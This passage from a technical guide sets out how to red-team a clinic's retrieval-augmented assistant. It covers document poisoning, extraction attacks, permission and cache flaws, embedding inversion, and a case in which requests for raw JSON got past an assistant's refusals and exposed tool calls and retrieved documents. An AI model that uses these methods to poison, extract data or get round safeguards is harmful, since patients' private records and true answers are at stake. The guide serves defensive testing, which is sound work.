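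signal retention rate = max_c s(q, c) / s(q, D)

Here s(q, D) is the similarity between the question and the whole planted document, and the numerator is the similarity between the question and the document's best-matching chunk. If the whole document scores 0.80 and its best chunk 0.56, the retention rate is 0.70. The rerankers in the study reliably kept a chunk when the rate was above 0.70.

| Attack | Median retention, 128 characters | Median retention, 512 characters |
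|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0.32 | about 0.7 |
| RAG Paradox | 0.34 | about 0.7 |
| Joint-GCG | 0.30 | about 0.7 |
| CRCP | 0.81 | 0.95 |

With 128-character chunks, every document from the three older attacks fell below 0.70, compared with 7% of the CRCP documents. But 128 characters is about 20 words, much shorter than the 128-token chunks in Hu and colleagues' tests. A clinic that uses paragraph-sized chunks would probably get less protection from splitting documents.

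The measure also covers only how well a chunk matches the question. A chunk that repeats the question but has lost the false hours could score above 1 and still be harmless. Testers therefore need to check that the retrieved chunk contains the false answer.

It isn't clear how much of PoisonedRAG's fall to 13.3% comes from chunking. CRCP's 92.2% matches its results with 512-character chunks, whereas with 128-character chunks it succeeded only 80–85% of the time. If the main comparison used the larger size, PoisonedRAG's typical document was already close to the survival level, and the reranker probably caused much of the fall. The study's breakdown doesn't settle this, because its text describes the reranker as the most important factor, but its table shows a larger drop when the team removed a different part of the attack.

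Late chunking runs the whole document through the embedding model before splitting it, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the surrounding text. This lowered CRCP's success rate to 70–74% with 128-character chunks but made little difference with 512-character chunks.

Defences that compare passages or use the model's own knowledge gave only partial protection. TrustRAG reduced CRCP's success rate on GPT-4o from 92.2% to 69.0%, Astute RAG to 73.1% and InstructRAG to 84.1%.

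#### Reworded questions and scraped pages

Hu and colleagues had found a similar gap in February 2026. They used 128-token chunks, retrieved three per question, and mostly asked about the Harry Potter books. With Llama-3-8B, their attack succeeded on 88% of the questions, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best of the older attacks.

When the questions were reworded, as real users would reword them, the paper's own attack lost only 7% of its success, while the older attacks lost a further 40–50%. If a team plants a document for one exact wording and then asks a slightly different question, the attack may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with the team's defences.

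The clinic could also collect this kind of text without being targeted. Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners hide it in their own pages to spoil the answers of systems that copy them without permission. They tried this on the homepage of an invented academic. A RAG system could answer 40 questions from the original page but only two of them from the protected page, which looked the same to visitors. If the clinic collects web pages, its testers should check for hidden text even on sites that have no reason to attack it.

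### Why the studies disagree about reranking

Reranking looks very effective in Nie and colleagues' results and fairly weak in Hu and colleagues', where it lowered their attack's success rate from 88% to 78%. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports an effect between the two. A small reranker reduced the share of questions with a planted passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Larger rerankers reduced it to about 68%, and combining the small one with keyword search reduced it to 67.3%.

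One likely reason is that the reranker in Nie and colleagues' system could discard chunks, because it chose a smaller set from a longer list of candidates. Hu and colleagues seem to have used theirs only to reorder chunks that the model would see anyway, and they explain the small effect by saying that order made little difference to the answer.

Suppose the clinic's planted notice ranks fourth by embedding similarity and ninth after reranking. If the system retrieves 20 chunks and keeps five, the reranker removes the notice. If the system retrieves five and keeps all five, the reranker can only change the notice's position in the prompt. Testers should therefore record how many chunks enter the reranker and how many leave it.

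The attacks were also different. The largest drops Nie and colleagues found were for older attacks designed without a reranker in mind, while Hu and colleagues' short passages state the false answer directly. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (November 2026) also found that existing attacks did much worse against systems with a reranker. But an attacker may know which reranker the system uses and prepare for it. The paper describes this as realistic because rerankers are often small and publicly available.

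It also reports that adding the same question to every candidate before reranking largely neutralises one line of attack, presumably because repeating the question no longer gives a planted document an advantage. The clinic could test this change with little effort on saved candidate lists, along with ordinary questions to check that the ranking is still good.

### When a replayed attack fails

A published attack may fail on replay only because the chunker split the text in the wrong place. To check, the clinic's testers can put the same notice into the staging index as a single chunk, then compare the results with the reranker on and off.

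Suppose they ask about Saturday opening in 50 ways and count how often the false hours reach the prompt:

| How the notice entered the index | Reranker off | Reranker on |
|---|---|---|
| As one uncut chunk | 42 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Through the normal chunker | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Through the chunker, after 60 extra words of harmless text | 40 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

Most of the clinic's protection came from where the cut fell, which depended on the length of the newsletter's introduction. Sixty words about parking were enough to undo it. A team that ran only the normal test would report 4 of 50 and might credit the reranker instead.

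The testers should therefore vary the chunk size, the position of the notice and the wording of the question. Three chunk sizes, four positions and five wordings give 60 runs. One chunk size should be the production setting, and the other two should be smaller and larger in case a developer later changes it. The testers can start the notice at the beginning of a chunk, then a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

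Testers need to re-index the whole corpus for each chunk size. If they resized only the planted document, it would compete with chunks of a different length, and they would be testing a system that nobody uses. They should also report the worst position separately from the average, because an attacker who can send several letters to the referral mailbox needs only one of them to be cut in a favourable place.

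### Records, chunks and triplets in the extraction test

How records are cut also affects how much personal data a query can retrieve. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the KDD benchmark, compared three ways of storing the same medical conversations and company emails. One index held whole records. Another held fixed-length chunks with 20% overlap, cut from records joined end to end. The third held graph triplets, short statements linking two things, such as (Ms Brandt, has, epilepsy).

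The benchmark divided the amount of private information retrieved by the number of tokens retrieved, because a triplet is so much shorter than an email that comparing the number of leaked items would have been unfair. By this measure, fixed-length chunks exposed the least for every attack, and triplets exposed the most. Chunking broke up the records, and because the chunks overlapped, attackers often retrieved the same text twice. Triplets leave out most of the harmless text around a private fact.

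The result may look different per query. Suppose a referral letter has 200 tokens and contains four private facts, while a triplet has eight tokens and contains one. With k = 3:

| Index | Facts per query | Tokens per query | Tokens per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole letters | 12 | 600 | 50 |
| Triplets | 3 | 24 | 8 |

Measured per token, the triplets look about six times worse, but each query exposes only a quarter as many facts. That advantage disappears if the system retrieves 12 triplets at a time. The clinic should therefore count exposed patients and details per query, using the value of k its system actually uses.

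These scores measure what the retriever returned, not how much of it the model would have repeated. Joining records before cutting them also creates a risk that the scores don't capture. One chunk can contain the end of a North patient's letter and the start of a South patient's, and neither branch's permission label would be right for it. The clinic should cut each record separately.

Another option is to rewrite the whole corpus before indexing it, as SAGE does. In the KDD benchmark, SAGE made replies less similar to the original text than the other defences did. The researchers estimated that rewriting 517,000 emails would cost $6,097 and take more than ten days, so they tested it only on small Harry Potter and Pokémon collections. At the estimated prices per record, rewriting the clinic's 5,000 documents would cost roughly $10 to $60. The cost is a smaller problem than SAGE's aim of keeping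 each document's meaning, because a reworded letter can still reveal that Ms Brandt has epilepsy. The Harry Potter and Pokémon tests can't show how often that would happen.

### How many chunks, and how close a match

In the ALDEN study, Lyu and colleagues raised k from 1 to 9 while keeping the number of queries at 250, and more chunks and personal details leaked. A leakage rate can mislead here because the maximum that the queries could reveal also grows with k. Suppose 250 queries leak 300 chunks with k = 3 and 600 with k = 9. The rate falls from 40% to 27%, although the leak has doubled. When k changes, the clinic should compare the counts rather than the rates.

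For ordinary medical questions, the length of the reply may matter more than k, the number of retrieved chunks. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5-nano with one to three chunks and found only a moderate increase in leakage. With the full context and a limit of 100 words per reply, the leakage rate fell from 54.6% to 14.8%. The replies remained useful, scoring 4.53 compared with 4.88 for three chunks without the limit. The paper attributes leakage mainly to wordy answers.

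A word limit is easy to add and worth testing, but it works better against accidental leaks than against an attacker. A diagnosis fits in a few words, and an attacker can keep asking for the rest of the letter.

#### Similarity thresholds

The system can also exclude any chunk whose similarity score is below a minimum. In the KDD benchmark, raising this threshold to 0 changed nothing. At 0.3, retrieval fell for attacks that use random or unnatural queries, which mostly scored around 0.2. It fell less for CopyBreak and IKEA, which write natural sentences that score around 0.4. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 nearly stopped extraction for almost all the attacks, but the system also missed many more of the documents it should have found.

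In the benchmark's main comparison, a threshold reduced DGEA's coverage from 60.9% to 24.0% and CopyBreak's from 26.5% to 22.4%. IKEA's coverage rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, but it may not have found more documents, because the benchmark's formula divides by the number of chunks retrieved, which a threshold can reduce. In Chinese, DGEA's coverage fell from 51.0% to 29.0% and IKEA's from 15.8% to 13.7%.

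A similarity threshold that works in one system may be useless in another. In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues set a minimum score of 0.75, and the Pirates attack still extracted up to 88.3% of the possible emails. Some embedding models give high scores to loosely related texts, which may be why the stricter threshold offered little protection.

The clinic should therefore choose its threshold using its own questions. The testers can collect 200 ordinary questions from receptionists and note the score of the chunk that answers each one. If 30 of those chunks score below 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the evidence for 15% of the questions. The testers can run the extraction attacks at the highest threshold the staff can accept. That threshold won't stop a North receptionist who asks a clear question about a South patient, because the patient's record will score well.

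### Rewriting, summarising and reranking

Many systems have a query rewriter, which turns the user's question into several searches. These may rephrase the question, cover part of it, or look for an opposing view. Some systems also have a summariser, which shortens the retrieved text before the main model sees it.

Zhang and colleagues added a reranker, a rewriter and a summariser one after another and tested each version with six models. The table shows averages across the models. Faithfulness measures how closely the system's ordinary answers stick to the retrieved documents, with 100 as the maximum.

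| Corpus | Coverage, before and after the rewriter | Leakage, before and after the summariser | Faithfulness, before and after the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 83%, 79% | 6.4%, 0.6% | 64, 35 |
| Medical | 52%, 69% | 11.4%, 7.7% | 56, 52 |
| Financial | 84%, 89% | 17.6%, 6.8% | 71, 61 |

The rewriter raised coverage on the medical and financial corpora but not on the scientific one. By running several searches, a rewriter can find documents that the attacker's own query would have missed, which can make a badly written attack more productive. But leakage changed little or fell, probably because the model still had to copy the retrieved text for it to leak. In a poisoning test, a rewriter may help the defender, as it did against some of the planted phishing emails. The clinic needs to run both tests before turning on a rewriter.

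The summariser reduced average leakage everywhere but made answers less faithful. On the medical corpus, though, leakage rose for some models, from 4.0% to 7.0% with Kimi-K2 and from 6.8% to 8.0% with DeepSeek-V3.

Even the successful results may overstate how well summarising protects personal data. A short enough summary falls below LeakDojo's cutoff for copied text, even if it reveals personal details. LeakDojo's summariser was instructed to copy relevant passages exactly and keep all numbers and dates. At the clinic, such a summary could omit the letterhead but keep the patient number, appointment and diagnosis. In the ALDEN study, Lyu and colleagues found that summarising did not substantially reduce the number of leaked chunks. The two studies used different attacks and ways of counting, so a clinic should search the summaries for its planted details before relying on summarising.

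Reranking made little difference to leakage in either study. LeakDojo found no statistically significant link between the two. Average leakage changed by less than one percentage point on two corpora and fell from 24.7% to 20.1% on the third. This is not very surprising, because an untargeted extraction attack can use almost any document that reaches the prompt, whereas a poisoning attack needs a particular one. An extraction attacker still obtains a patient's letter if the reranker replaces it with another patient's.

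### One patient record, cut three ways

When a system retrieves a chunk, all the facts in it enter the prompt, even if the question needs only one. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asked for the dates of a golf tournament, and the system retrieved an email that contained them along with several email addresses, a street address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers. The normal reply gave only the dates, but all the contact details were in the prompt.

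Suppose one of the clinic's planted referral letters is 120 words long and has these details:

| Detail | Position in the letter |
|---|---|
| Name and patient number | Words 1–6 |
| Home address | Words 12–20 |
| Appointment | Words 42–48 |
| Diagnosis | Words 62–66 |
| Medication | Words 84–88 |
| Job | Words 100–106 |

The testers cut the letter into small chunks of 30 words, large chunks of 80 words, and 50-word chunks that overlap by 10 words:

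| Chunking | Words in the chunk | Details that stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1–30 | Name, patient number, address |
| Small | 31–60 | Appointment |
| Small | 61–90 | Diagnosis, medication |
| Small | 91–120 | Job |
| Large | 1–80 | Name, patient number, address, appointment, diagnosis |
| Large | 81–120 | Medication, job |
| Overlapping | 1–50 | Name, patient number, address, appointment |
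| Overlapping | 41–90 | Appointment, diagnosis, medication |
| Overlapping | 81–120 | Medication, job |

A single large chunk links the patient's name to the diagnosis, while the small chunk containing the diagnosis doesn't identify anyone by itself. The overlapping chunks also separate the name from the diagnosis, but each includes the appointment time. Someone who retrieves the two chunks in different sessions can match them by that time, then use the medication to add the patient's job.

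Small chunks offer less protection than they appear to in the table. If k is 4 and all four pieces of a letter score well, the system puts the whole letter in the prompt. Some developers also add the document's title to every chunk so that the retriever can match the chunk to the right person. If the title is the patient's name, every chunk identifies the patient. Small chunks can also make ordinary answers worse, because the model may receive the name of a medication without the warning that followed it.

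Smaller chunks don't protect a patient whose name and diagnosis still share a chunk, which will often happen. By the formula for planted passages, if both are in one ten-word phrase and the cuts fall at random, 30-word chunks keep the phrase whole 70% of the time. A chunker that cuts only between sentences would almost never split it. In a table with one patient per row, the details also stay together unless the chunker cuts through the row.

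The testers can measure this before sending any queries. A program counts how many of the 200 planted records have an identifying detail and the sensitive detail in the same chunk. Suppose it finds 140 with the current chunk size and 90 after the clinic halves it. The change makes 50 patients harder to identify from one chunk, though an attacker may still be able to combine chunks. The other 90 are as exposed as before, and their protection depends on whether the system checks who is asking before it retrieves the chunk.

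## Faults in serving: permissions, raw output and stale copies

Similarity scores don't depend on who is asking, so developers have to add a permission check. They can put it in the search, between the search and the prompt, or in the model's instructions.

### Where the permission check goes

Suppose the staging copy holds a planted letter about Ms Lund, a fictional South patient with epilepsy. A South receptionist, who is allowed to read the letter, and a North receptionist, who isn't, both ask the system why she is coming in.

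| Where the check is | South receptionist | North receptionist | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the search | The search returns the letter | The search skips the letter | The letter has the wrong branch label, so the wrong receptionist gets it |
| After the search | A program keeps the letter | The program removes the letter before building the prompt | One feature skips the program, or North letters crowd this one out of the South receptionist's results |
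| In the model's instructions | The model answers from the letter | The letter is in the prompt, and the model is supposed to withhold it | The model reveals the diagnosis when the question is worded differently |

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 documents from three fictional customers in one system and sent 300 questions from users asking about another customer's documents. Without permission checks, 98–100% of the questions retrieved at least one forbidden chunk. None did when the system checked permissions before the search and again on each chunk. They also sent 90 questions containing injected instructions. Without the checks, 62–80% of these retrieved forbidden text. With the checks, none did, because the software took the user's identity from the login, which the injected instructions could not change. The checks added about 19 milliseconds.

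The leaks also stopped when the user's own app requested the checked search, but a modified app could call an unchecked one instead. The clinic's testers should therefore send requests straight to the search service with a North login, bypassing the chat page.

#### Filtering after the search

A check after the search can keep records secret and still ruin the results. Suppose the system needs k chunks and fetches α times as many to allow for removals. It runs short when the forbidden share of those candidates exceeds

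1 − 1/α

With k = 5 and α = 4, the system fetches 20 candidates, and if more than 15 are forbidden, fewer than the required five remain. That should rarely happen with two branches. If 20 clinics shared the index equally and their documents matched equally well, only one of the 20 candidates would be permitted on average.

Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a collection and fetched twice as many candidates as needed. Too few results remained for 0.7% of queries when the hidden items were scattered and for 8% when they were clustered by subject. Fetching four times as many removed the shortfall. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many, but the share of correct chunks in their top five fell from 100% in a corpus of 100 chunks to 0.2% in one of 50,000. The share fell in exact proportion to the growth of the corpus, which may be a product of their artificial data, so a real corpus would probably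 do better.

A bug in the filter is more dangerous. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated one in application code, and it leaked another customer's documents in 0.2% of 1,000 queries. When the database applied the filter as part of the search, there were no leaks. Because the bug was simulated, the 0.2% doesn't show how common such bugs are. At that rate, a team sending 300 random queries would have a 55% chance of seeing no leak, so testers will do better to list every feature that searches the corpus, such as a "related documents" panel, and test each one.

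*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as "Insufficient alone". Its example filters during the search, filters the results again only as a backup, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. The same setup would suit the clinic.

#### Asking the model to withhold

Language models are unreliable at enforcing access permissions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained models to grant or refuse requests according to the user's role. Three of them granted 18%, 26% and 28% of the requests they should have refused. *ARBITER* (2025) used models to filter replies by role, with an accuracy of 82% for Qwen2.5 and 52% for DeepSeek-r1.

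These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a model that handled 99% of forbidden requests correctly would still leak ten records in every 1,000 requests, and each record would already be in the prompt and the logs.

The test is the same wherever the system checks permissions. Ms Lund's letter should appear among the chunks sent to the model for the South receptionist and never among those sent for the North receptionist. If it's missing from both, the search failed and the test proves nothing about permissions. If the search itself filters by permission, the letter shouldn't be among the North receptionist's search candidates either.

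A system can pass this test and still let a North receptionist look up North patients out of curiosity. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, points out that zero unauthorised retrieval does not show what authorised users can extract.

### Permissions that change after indexing

Many systems copy permissions onto each chunk during indexing, and the copies can go out of date. If the clinic stores a list of permitted employees on every chunk, moving one receptionist from North to South means changing thousands of chunks. If the manager makes the change at 9:00 a.m. and the system doesn't update the chunks until 2:00 the next morning, the receptionist can read North's records for another 17 hours.

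The database itself may add very little delay. Xu and colleagues hid 200 items one at a time in Milvus, a vector database. With strict settings for reading recent changes, no completed search returned an item after the change hiding it had been saved. With looser settings, items typically stayed visible for about 0.3 seconds. The test used one machine and a tiny collection, but it suggests the clinic should look for long delays in its own overnight jobs first.

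A better design stores only the branch on each chunk and looks up the receptionist's current role for every question. When a receptionist moves to another branch, only one entry has to change. The system still has to relabel a patient's chunks when the patient transfers from South to North. *5W1H+Which* (2026), a paper on keeping indexes up to date, recommends blocking access as soon as someone loses permission, without waiting for routine maintenance. The block should cover cached replies and tools as well as searches.

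To test this, a receptionist asks about a planted patient, the manager withdraws the receptionist's access, and the receptionist repeats the question in a new session every few seconds until the system stops giving the answer. The receptionist should also continue the original conversation. Arceo and Narsing warn that retrieved text can stay in a conversation without permission being checked again, so the model may answer from the earlier messages without searching.

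### Several customers in one index

The clinic may rent its assistant from a company that serves other clinics. If the clinics share an index, one missing filter can expose one clinic's patient records to another. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in tool-using AI systems, cites Amazon's advice to use separate indexes or filters for each customer.

Separate indexes are safer but can duplicate documents that several groups are allowed to read. They also make it easier to remove a customer. Many vector databases store embeddings in a graph that links similar items, and *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that removing one group's items from a shared graph can break the links and force a full rebuild. For medical records, the extra storage is probably worth paying for.

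To test this, the vendor should create two test customers, each with a planted letter on the same subject, because the clinic can't search for another clinic's real patients. The testers should ask each customer's assistant about both letters, then send a request with one customer's login and the other's identifier. They should also check what each customer's administrators can see. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) scores leaks through shared logging separately from leaks in replies, because a system can keep the indexes apart and still mix the logs.

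### Caches keyed only by the question

Some systems save replies and reuse them for similar questions, which is faster and cheaper than running the model again. A semantic cache embeds each new question and compares it with earlier ones. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the system returns the saved reply.

Suppose a South receptionist asks, "Which patients are due this morning?" and the system saves the answer in a cache. If a North receptionist then asks the same question and the cache compares only questions, the North receptionist gets South's patient list. The system skips the search, so the permission filter never runs. The retrieval log contains no forbidden chunk, and a tester who checks only that log would record a pass.

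The setting that prevents this is easy to get wrong. The example in Microsoft's *llm semantic cache lookup policy* separates saved replies by subscription. If the whole clinic uses one subscription, North and South would still share a cache. Microsoft's *Get cached responses of Azure OpenAI API requests* explains that developers can combine several values, so the clinic could add the branch and the role. The combination needs to include everything the permission check uses. It may be simpler not to save replies that contain patient data.

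To test the cache, the South receptionist asks about Ms Lund twice, and the testers check the log to confirm that the second reply came from the cache. The North receptionist and a website visitor then ask the same question before the saved reply expires. Without the repeated South question, the testers might find no leak only because the cache was switched off.

A shared cache also lets an attacker change answers without planting a document. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, wrote questions that differed in meaning from a victim's question but had a similar enough embedding to match it. The victim received the reply saved for the attacker's question, with a hit rate of 86%. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, reduced such hits to almost zero by also generating the first few words of a fresh reply and checking that they match the saved one.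 Their defence targets saved replies that don't fit the question. South's patient list does fit the North receptionist's question, so the clinic would still need to separate the cache by permission.

### The Quarkslab engagement

A user can be entitled to see an answer but not everything the model used to write it. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer's support assistant in a pre-production environment. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model.

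The team made more than 200 attempts. They used PyRIT to send series of prompts and longer conversations, and replayed promising ones by hand in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. The first 129 attempts all tried to make the assistant reveal something about itself, and all failed. They included legitimate questions with a question about the assistant mixed in, disguised requests, role-play, fake debugging records and fake tool results.

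The team then stopped asking for information about the assistant and demanded a particular output format instead. The first attempt of this kind failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak. When the team asked for raw JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the replies exposed:

- the component that routed questions, and the agents it routed them to
- tool calls and their arguments
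- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures for support staff
- the output of the safety classifier

A small script then collected the knowledge base subject by subject.

To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a rebuilt system:

| | Customer's system | Rebuilt lab |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Not named | MediFail Health, an invented health insurer |
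| Model | Unknown to the testers | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Documents | The customer's internal procedures | Four fictional procedures |
| What it provides | The count of attempts and the kinds of data that leaked | The worked examples, including the raw data behind an insurance claim |

The server in the lab sent the model's output to the user unchanged. The lab shows how the leak works, but El Yadini warns against inferring success rates from it.

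The system had given the model tool results and documents to use in writing an answer. The model summarised them when the user asked for prose, but copied them when the user asked for raw data. The rule in the system prompt covered questions about the assistant, and a question about a claim didn't look like one, whatever format the user wanted. A query screen could miss the request for the same reason. El Yadini therefore concludes that filtering the reply itself is the only reliable fix. LangChain, the software framework that connected the parts, did not cause the fault.

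The argument for checking the reply is convincing, but "only" goes a little too far, because the clinic can also give the model less to copy. If the appointment tool returns just a time and a doctor's name instead of the patient's whole record, raw output reveals much less. The filter can then block tool names, internal field names and document metadata, which don't belong in an ordinary answer. It will still miss a diagnosis in a normal sentence, so it can't replace the permission check.

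The clinic's testers can look for this fault by putting markers where no user should see them, such as in an unused field of a tool's result, a document's metadata or a classifier label. They ask ordinary questions and request the answers as prose, a table, a list and structured data. They search everything the server sends for the markers, including fields that the chat page doesn't display, and repeat each request in several fresh sessions. A receptionist may have a good reason to want a table, so the testers should also check that the filter allows ordinary tables.

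After 129 failed attacks, the formula for trials with no successes would have given an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate, but a new kind of attack worked two attempts later.

### What remains after someone deletes a file

Deleting a file from the shared drive doesn't remove its chunks from the index unless another program deletes them too.

Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, used one invented refund policy to show that a system can keep serving text after it has been withdrawn at the source. An unreviewed edit changed the refund limit from 30 days to 180 and entered the corpus. Eric then withdrew the edited version at the source without rebuilding the corpus. All five test queries still retrieved the 180-day text, because the retriever did not check the source. After the rebuild, none of them did. The test used one document and simple word matching, with no vector database, so the five queries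 amount to one demonstration.

Updates can also leave old chunks behind. Suppose a letter has six chunks and its corrected version has four. A program that overwrites chunks by number will replace the first four and leave the old fifth and sixth in place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting every chunk with the document's identifier before adding the new ones.

The clinic can follow one planted letter through all its copies. The testers ask about it, delete the source file and then check each place:

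| Copy | Test after deletion | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Live index | Repeat the question until the letter disappears | Delete all chunks by document identifier |
| Index files on disk | Look for the letter's embedding in the files | Rebuild the index and destroy the old files |
| Backups | Restore one to the staging copy and search it | Keep a list of deletions and apply it after every restore |
| Cached replies | Repeat the exact question asked before deletion | Clear replies that used the letter |
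| Conversation memory | Ask in the old conversation and in a new one | Delete saved text that came from the letter |
| Logs and traces | Search them for the planted details | Remove personal data before saving, and set a deletion date |

Xu and colleagues recommend keeping deletion records for as long as any backup could restore a deleted document, but they didn't test a restore. The clinic should test one, because a working backup will also restore the deleted letter.

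#### Deleted embeddings

Deleting chunks through the database's normal commands may only hide them. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia records in ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500. Ordinary requests no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file, virtually unchanged. The FAISS index they tested had no working delete command. In Weaviate, the files grew after deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained, but the researchers couldn't extract them.

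Software can often reconstruct some of the original text from an embedding. The team used a program that repeatedly adjusts a guess until its embedding is close to the stored one. From 98 deleted biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. It also recovered these details from 1,000 synthetic clinical records:

| Detail | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Patient's first name | 65.0% |
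| Patient's surname | 49.9% |
| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
| Date of birth | 0% |
| Medical record number | 0% |

The clinic's patient-number markers would therefore miss this kind of leak completely. Testers need to look for the planted names and diagnoses instead.

The synthetic records were easier to recover than real ones. On 100 real intensive-care notes, the same program recovered almost nothing. Further training on medical text and a better search method improved the results considerably, so poor recovery today isn't a reason to keep the embeddings. The attacker also needs the index files or a backup, which a dishonest administrator could get but a patient using the website couldn't.

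Newer embedding models don't remove the risk. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from a commercial OpenAI model's embeddings, counting exact matches except for capitalization and spacing. The texts were only 60–80 characters long, much shorter than a typical chunk, and the researchers didn't measure how many sensitive details they recovered. They still recommend access controls for stored embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) used one method for every embedding model it tested and reported leakage above 80% on company emails.

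Changing the embeddings before storing them helps only if the attacker can't undo the change. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes designs that rotate embeddings differently for each access policy. Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated their embeddings and cut the overlap between recovered and original text from 0.207 to 0.073. An attacker who also had the rotation key could reverse the rotation, and the overlap rose to 0.215.

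They propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. The key must be erased from the disk itself, because an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable there. Rebuilding the index doesn't protect against someone who copied the files earlier, and encrypting at the time of deletion presumably doesn't either, because an older backup would still hold readable embeddings. The clinic therefore also needs to restrict access to its backups and delete them on a schedule.

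#### Logs, traces and memory

Developers often record each step of a request in a trace to help with debugging. A trace may contain personal data that neither the model nor the user saw. If a tool returns a patient's full record and a program removes the diagnosis before calling the model, the monitoring platform may already have saved the original. In *Day 17｜工具只回了一句錯誤訊息，Agent 就被騙了*, justin_log (2026) advises cleaning tool results before they enter the trace. To check whether removed data is still being saved, testers can put a marker in the part of the result that the program removes, then search the monitoring platform for it.

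Sharing logs can expose data that looks unreadable. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers collected 315,320 encrypted blocks of model reasoning from public repositories. Developers had shared the blocks in session logs without knowing what they contained. The researchers got other models from the same providers to decode them, and found 367 pieces of personal data and 182 login credentials. The clinic should remove such blocks before sending a log to a vendor for help.

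Some assistants also save facts from earlier conversations. Giving each user a separate memory prevents other users from searching it, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, found that a malicious tool could still extract memories from the information an assistant sends it. If the clinic adds memory, its testers should save a planted diagnosis there, ask the assistant to use a test tool that doesn't need the diagnosis, and inspect what the tool receives. The software should send each tool only the fields it needs, so that a booking tool gets the appointment time but not the diagnosis.

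## Turning findings into fixes and retests

By the end of the tests, the clinic may have logged dozens of failures. A fault often needs to be fixed somewhere other than where it appears. For example, if a diagnosis appears in a reply, a developer may add a filter to the reply, even though the cause is that the record was indexed with the wrong permission label.

### Writing a finding

In the targeted run described earlier, a North receptionist got details of five planted South patients from quoted emails. The testers might write up that finding like this:

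| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Staff chat, ordinary question that names a patient |
| Access needed | Any North receptionist's login |
| Stage that failed | Indexing, because quoted emails carry the wrong branch label |
| Data affected | South patients' names, appointments and diagnoses |
| Successes | 5 of 12 patients in quoted emails, 0 of 48 elsewhere |
| Reached the prompt | 9 of 12 in quoted emails |
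| Earliest stage where a fix would stop it | Indexing |
| Conditions | Date, run numbers, and versions of the model, parser and index |

The overall rate of 5 of 60 would hide the pattern that points to the cause. The prompt count shows that a single differently worded question could have leaked each of four more records. For a poisoning finding, the testers would record the question, the false answer and the correct answer instead of the data affected.

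Severity should depend mainly on how much harm one successful attack could do, how many people it could affect and how much access the attacker needs. The success rate matters less because attackers can try again. A diagnosis that leaks to website visitors once in 60 attempts is more urgent than false Saturday hours that appear in 40 of 50 replies. The testers should explain each rating in a sentence or two, since a score of 6.4 doesn't help the practice manager decide whether to switch the assistant off.

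Each finding also needs a retest that uses new material:

| Finding | Cause | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitor gets a patient's address | An old mailing list is in the corpus | Delete the list and its chunks | Search the parsed text for every name on the list |
| North login gets a South letter | Wrong branch label | Correct the label and filter in the search | Plant new patients and check the search candidates |
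| Reply repeats text hidden in a Word file | The parser extracts hidden text | Remove it during parsing | Hide new markers in other ways |
| Reply gives false Saturday hours | All staff can write to the shared drive | Take hours only from the manager's page | Plant reworded notices through every route |
| Request for raw data reveals tool results | The server sends the model's output unchanged | Send only approved fields | Ask for other formats and inspect everything sent |
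| Visitor gets a reply meant for staff | The cache compares only questions | Separate it by branch and role | Confirm a cache hit, then switch logins |
| Deleted letter still appears in answers | Old chunks remain | Delete by document identifier | Delete a new letter and time its disappearance |

### What to repair first

Most findings have several possible fixes. The clinic should consider them in this order:

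1. Remove personal data that doesn't need to be in the corpus.
2. Enforce permissions before retrieval.
3. Restrict who can write to the sources.
4. Limit what the reply can carry.
5. Add filters.

Once the clinic has deleted an address and all its copies, no query can retrieve it, whereas a filter has to recognise the address in every wording, language and format. The clinic fixes search permissions before it restricts write access because it can never fully close its referral mailbox. With those permissions in place, the assistant can't reveal records that the user's search was not allowed to return, even if a hostile letter gets in.

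A developer can switch on a filter in an afternoon, but cleaning 5,000 documents may take months. The clinic should use the filter in the meantime, or turn off the affected feature if the harm is serious, but keep the finding open until someone repairs the cause. The order of fixes applies only within a single finding. When comparing findings, the clinic should deal with a planted document that gives a false drug dose before a list of old addresses.

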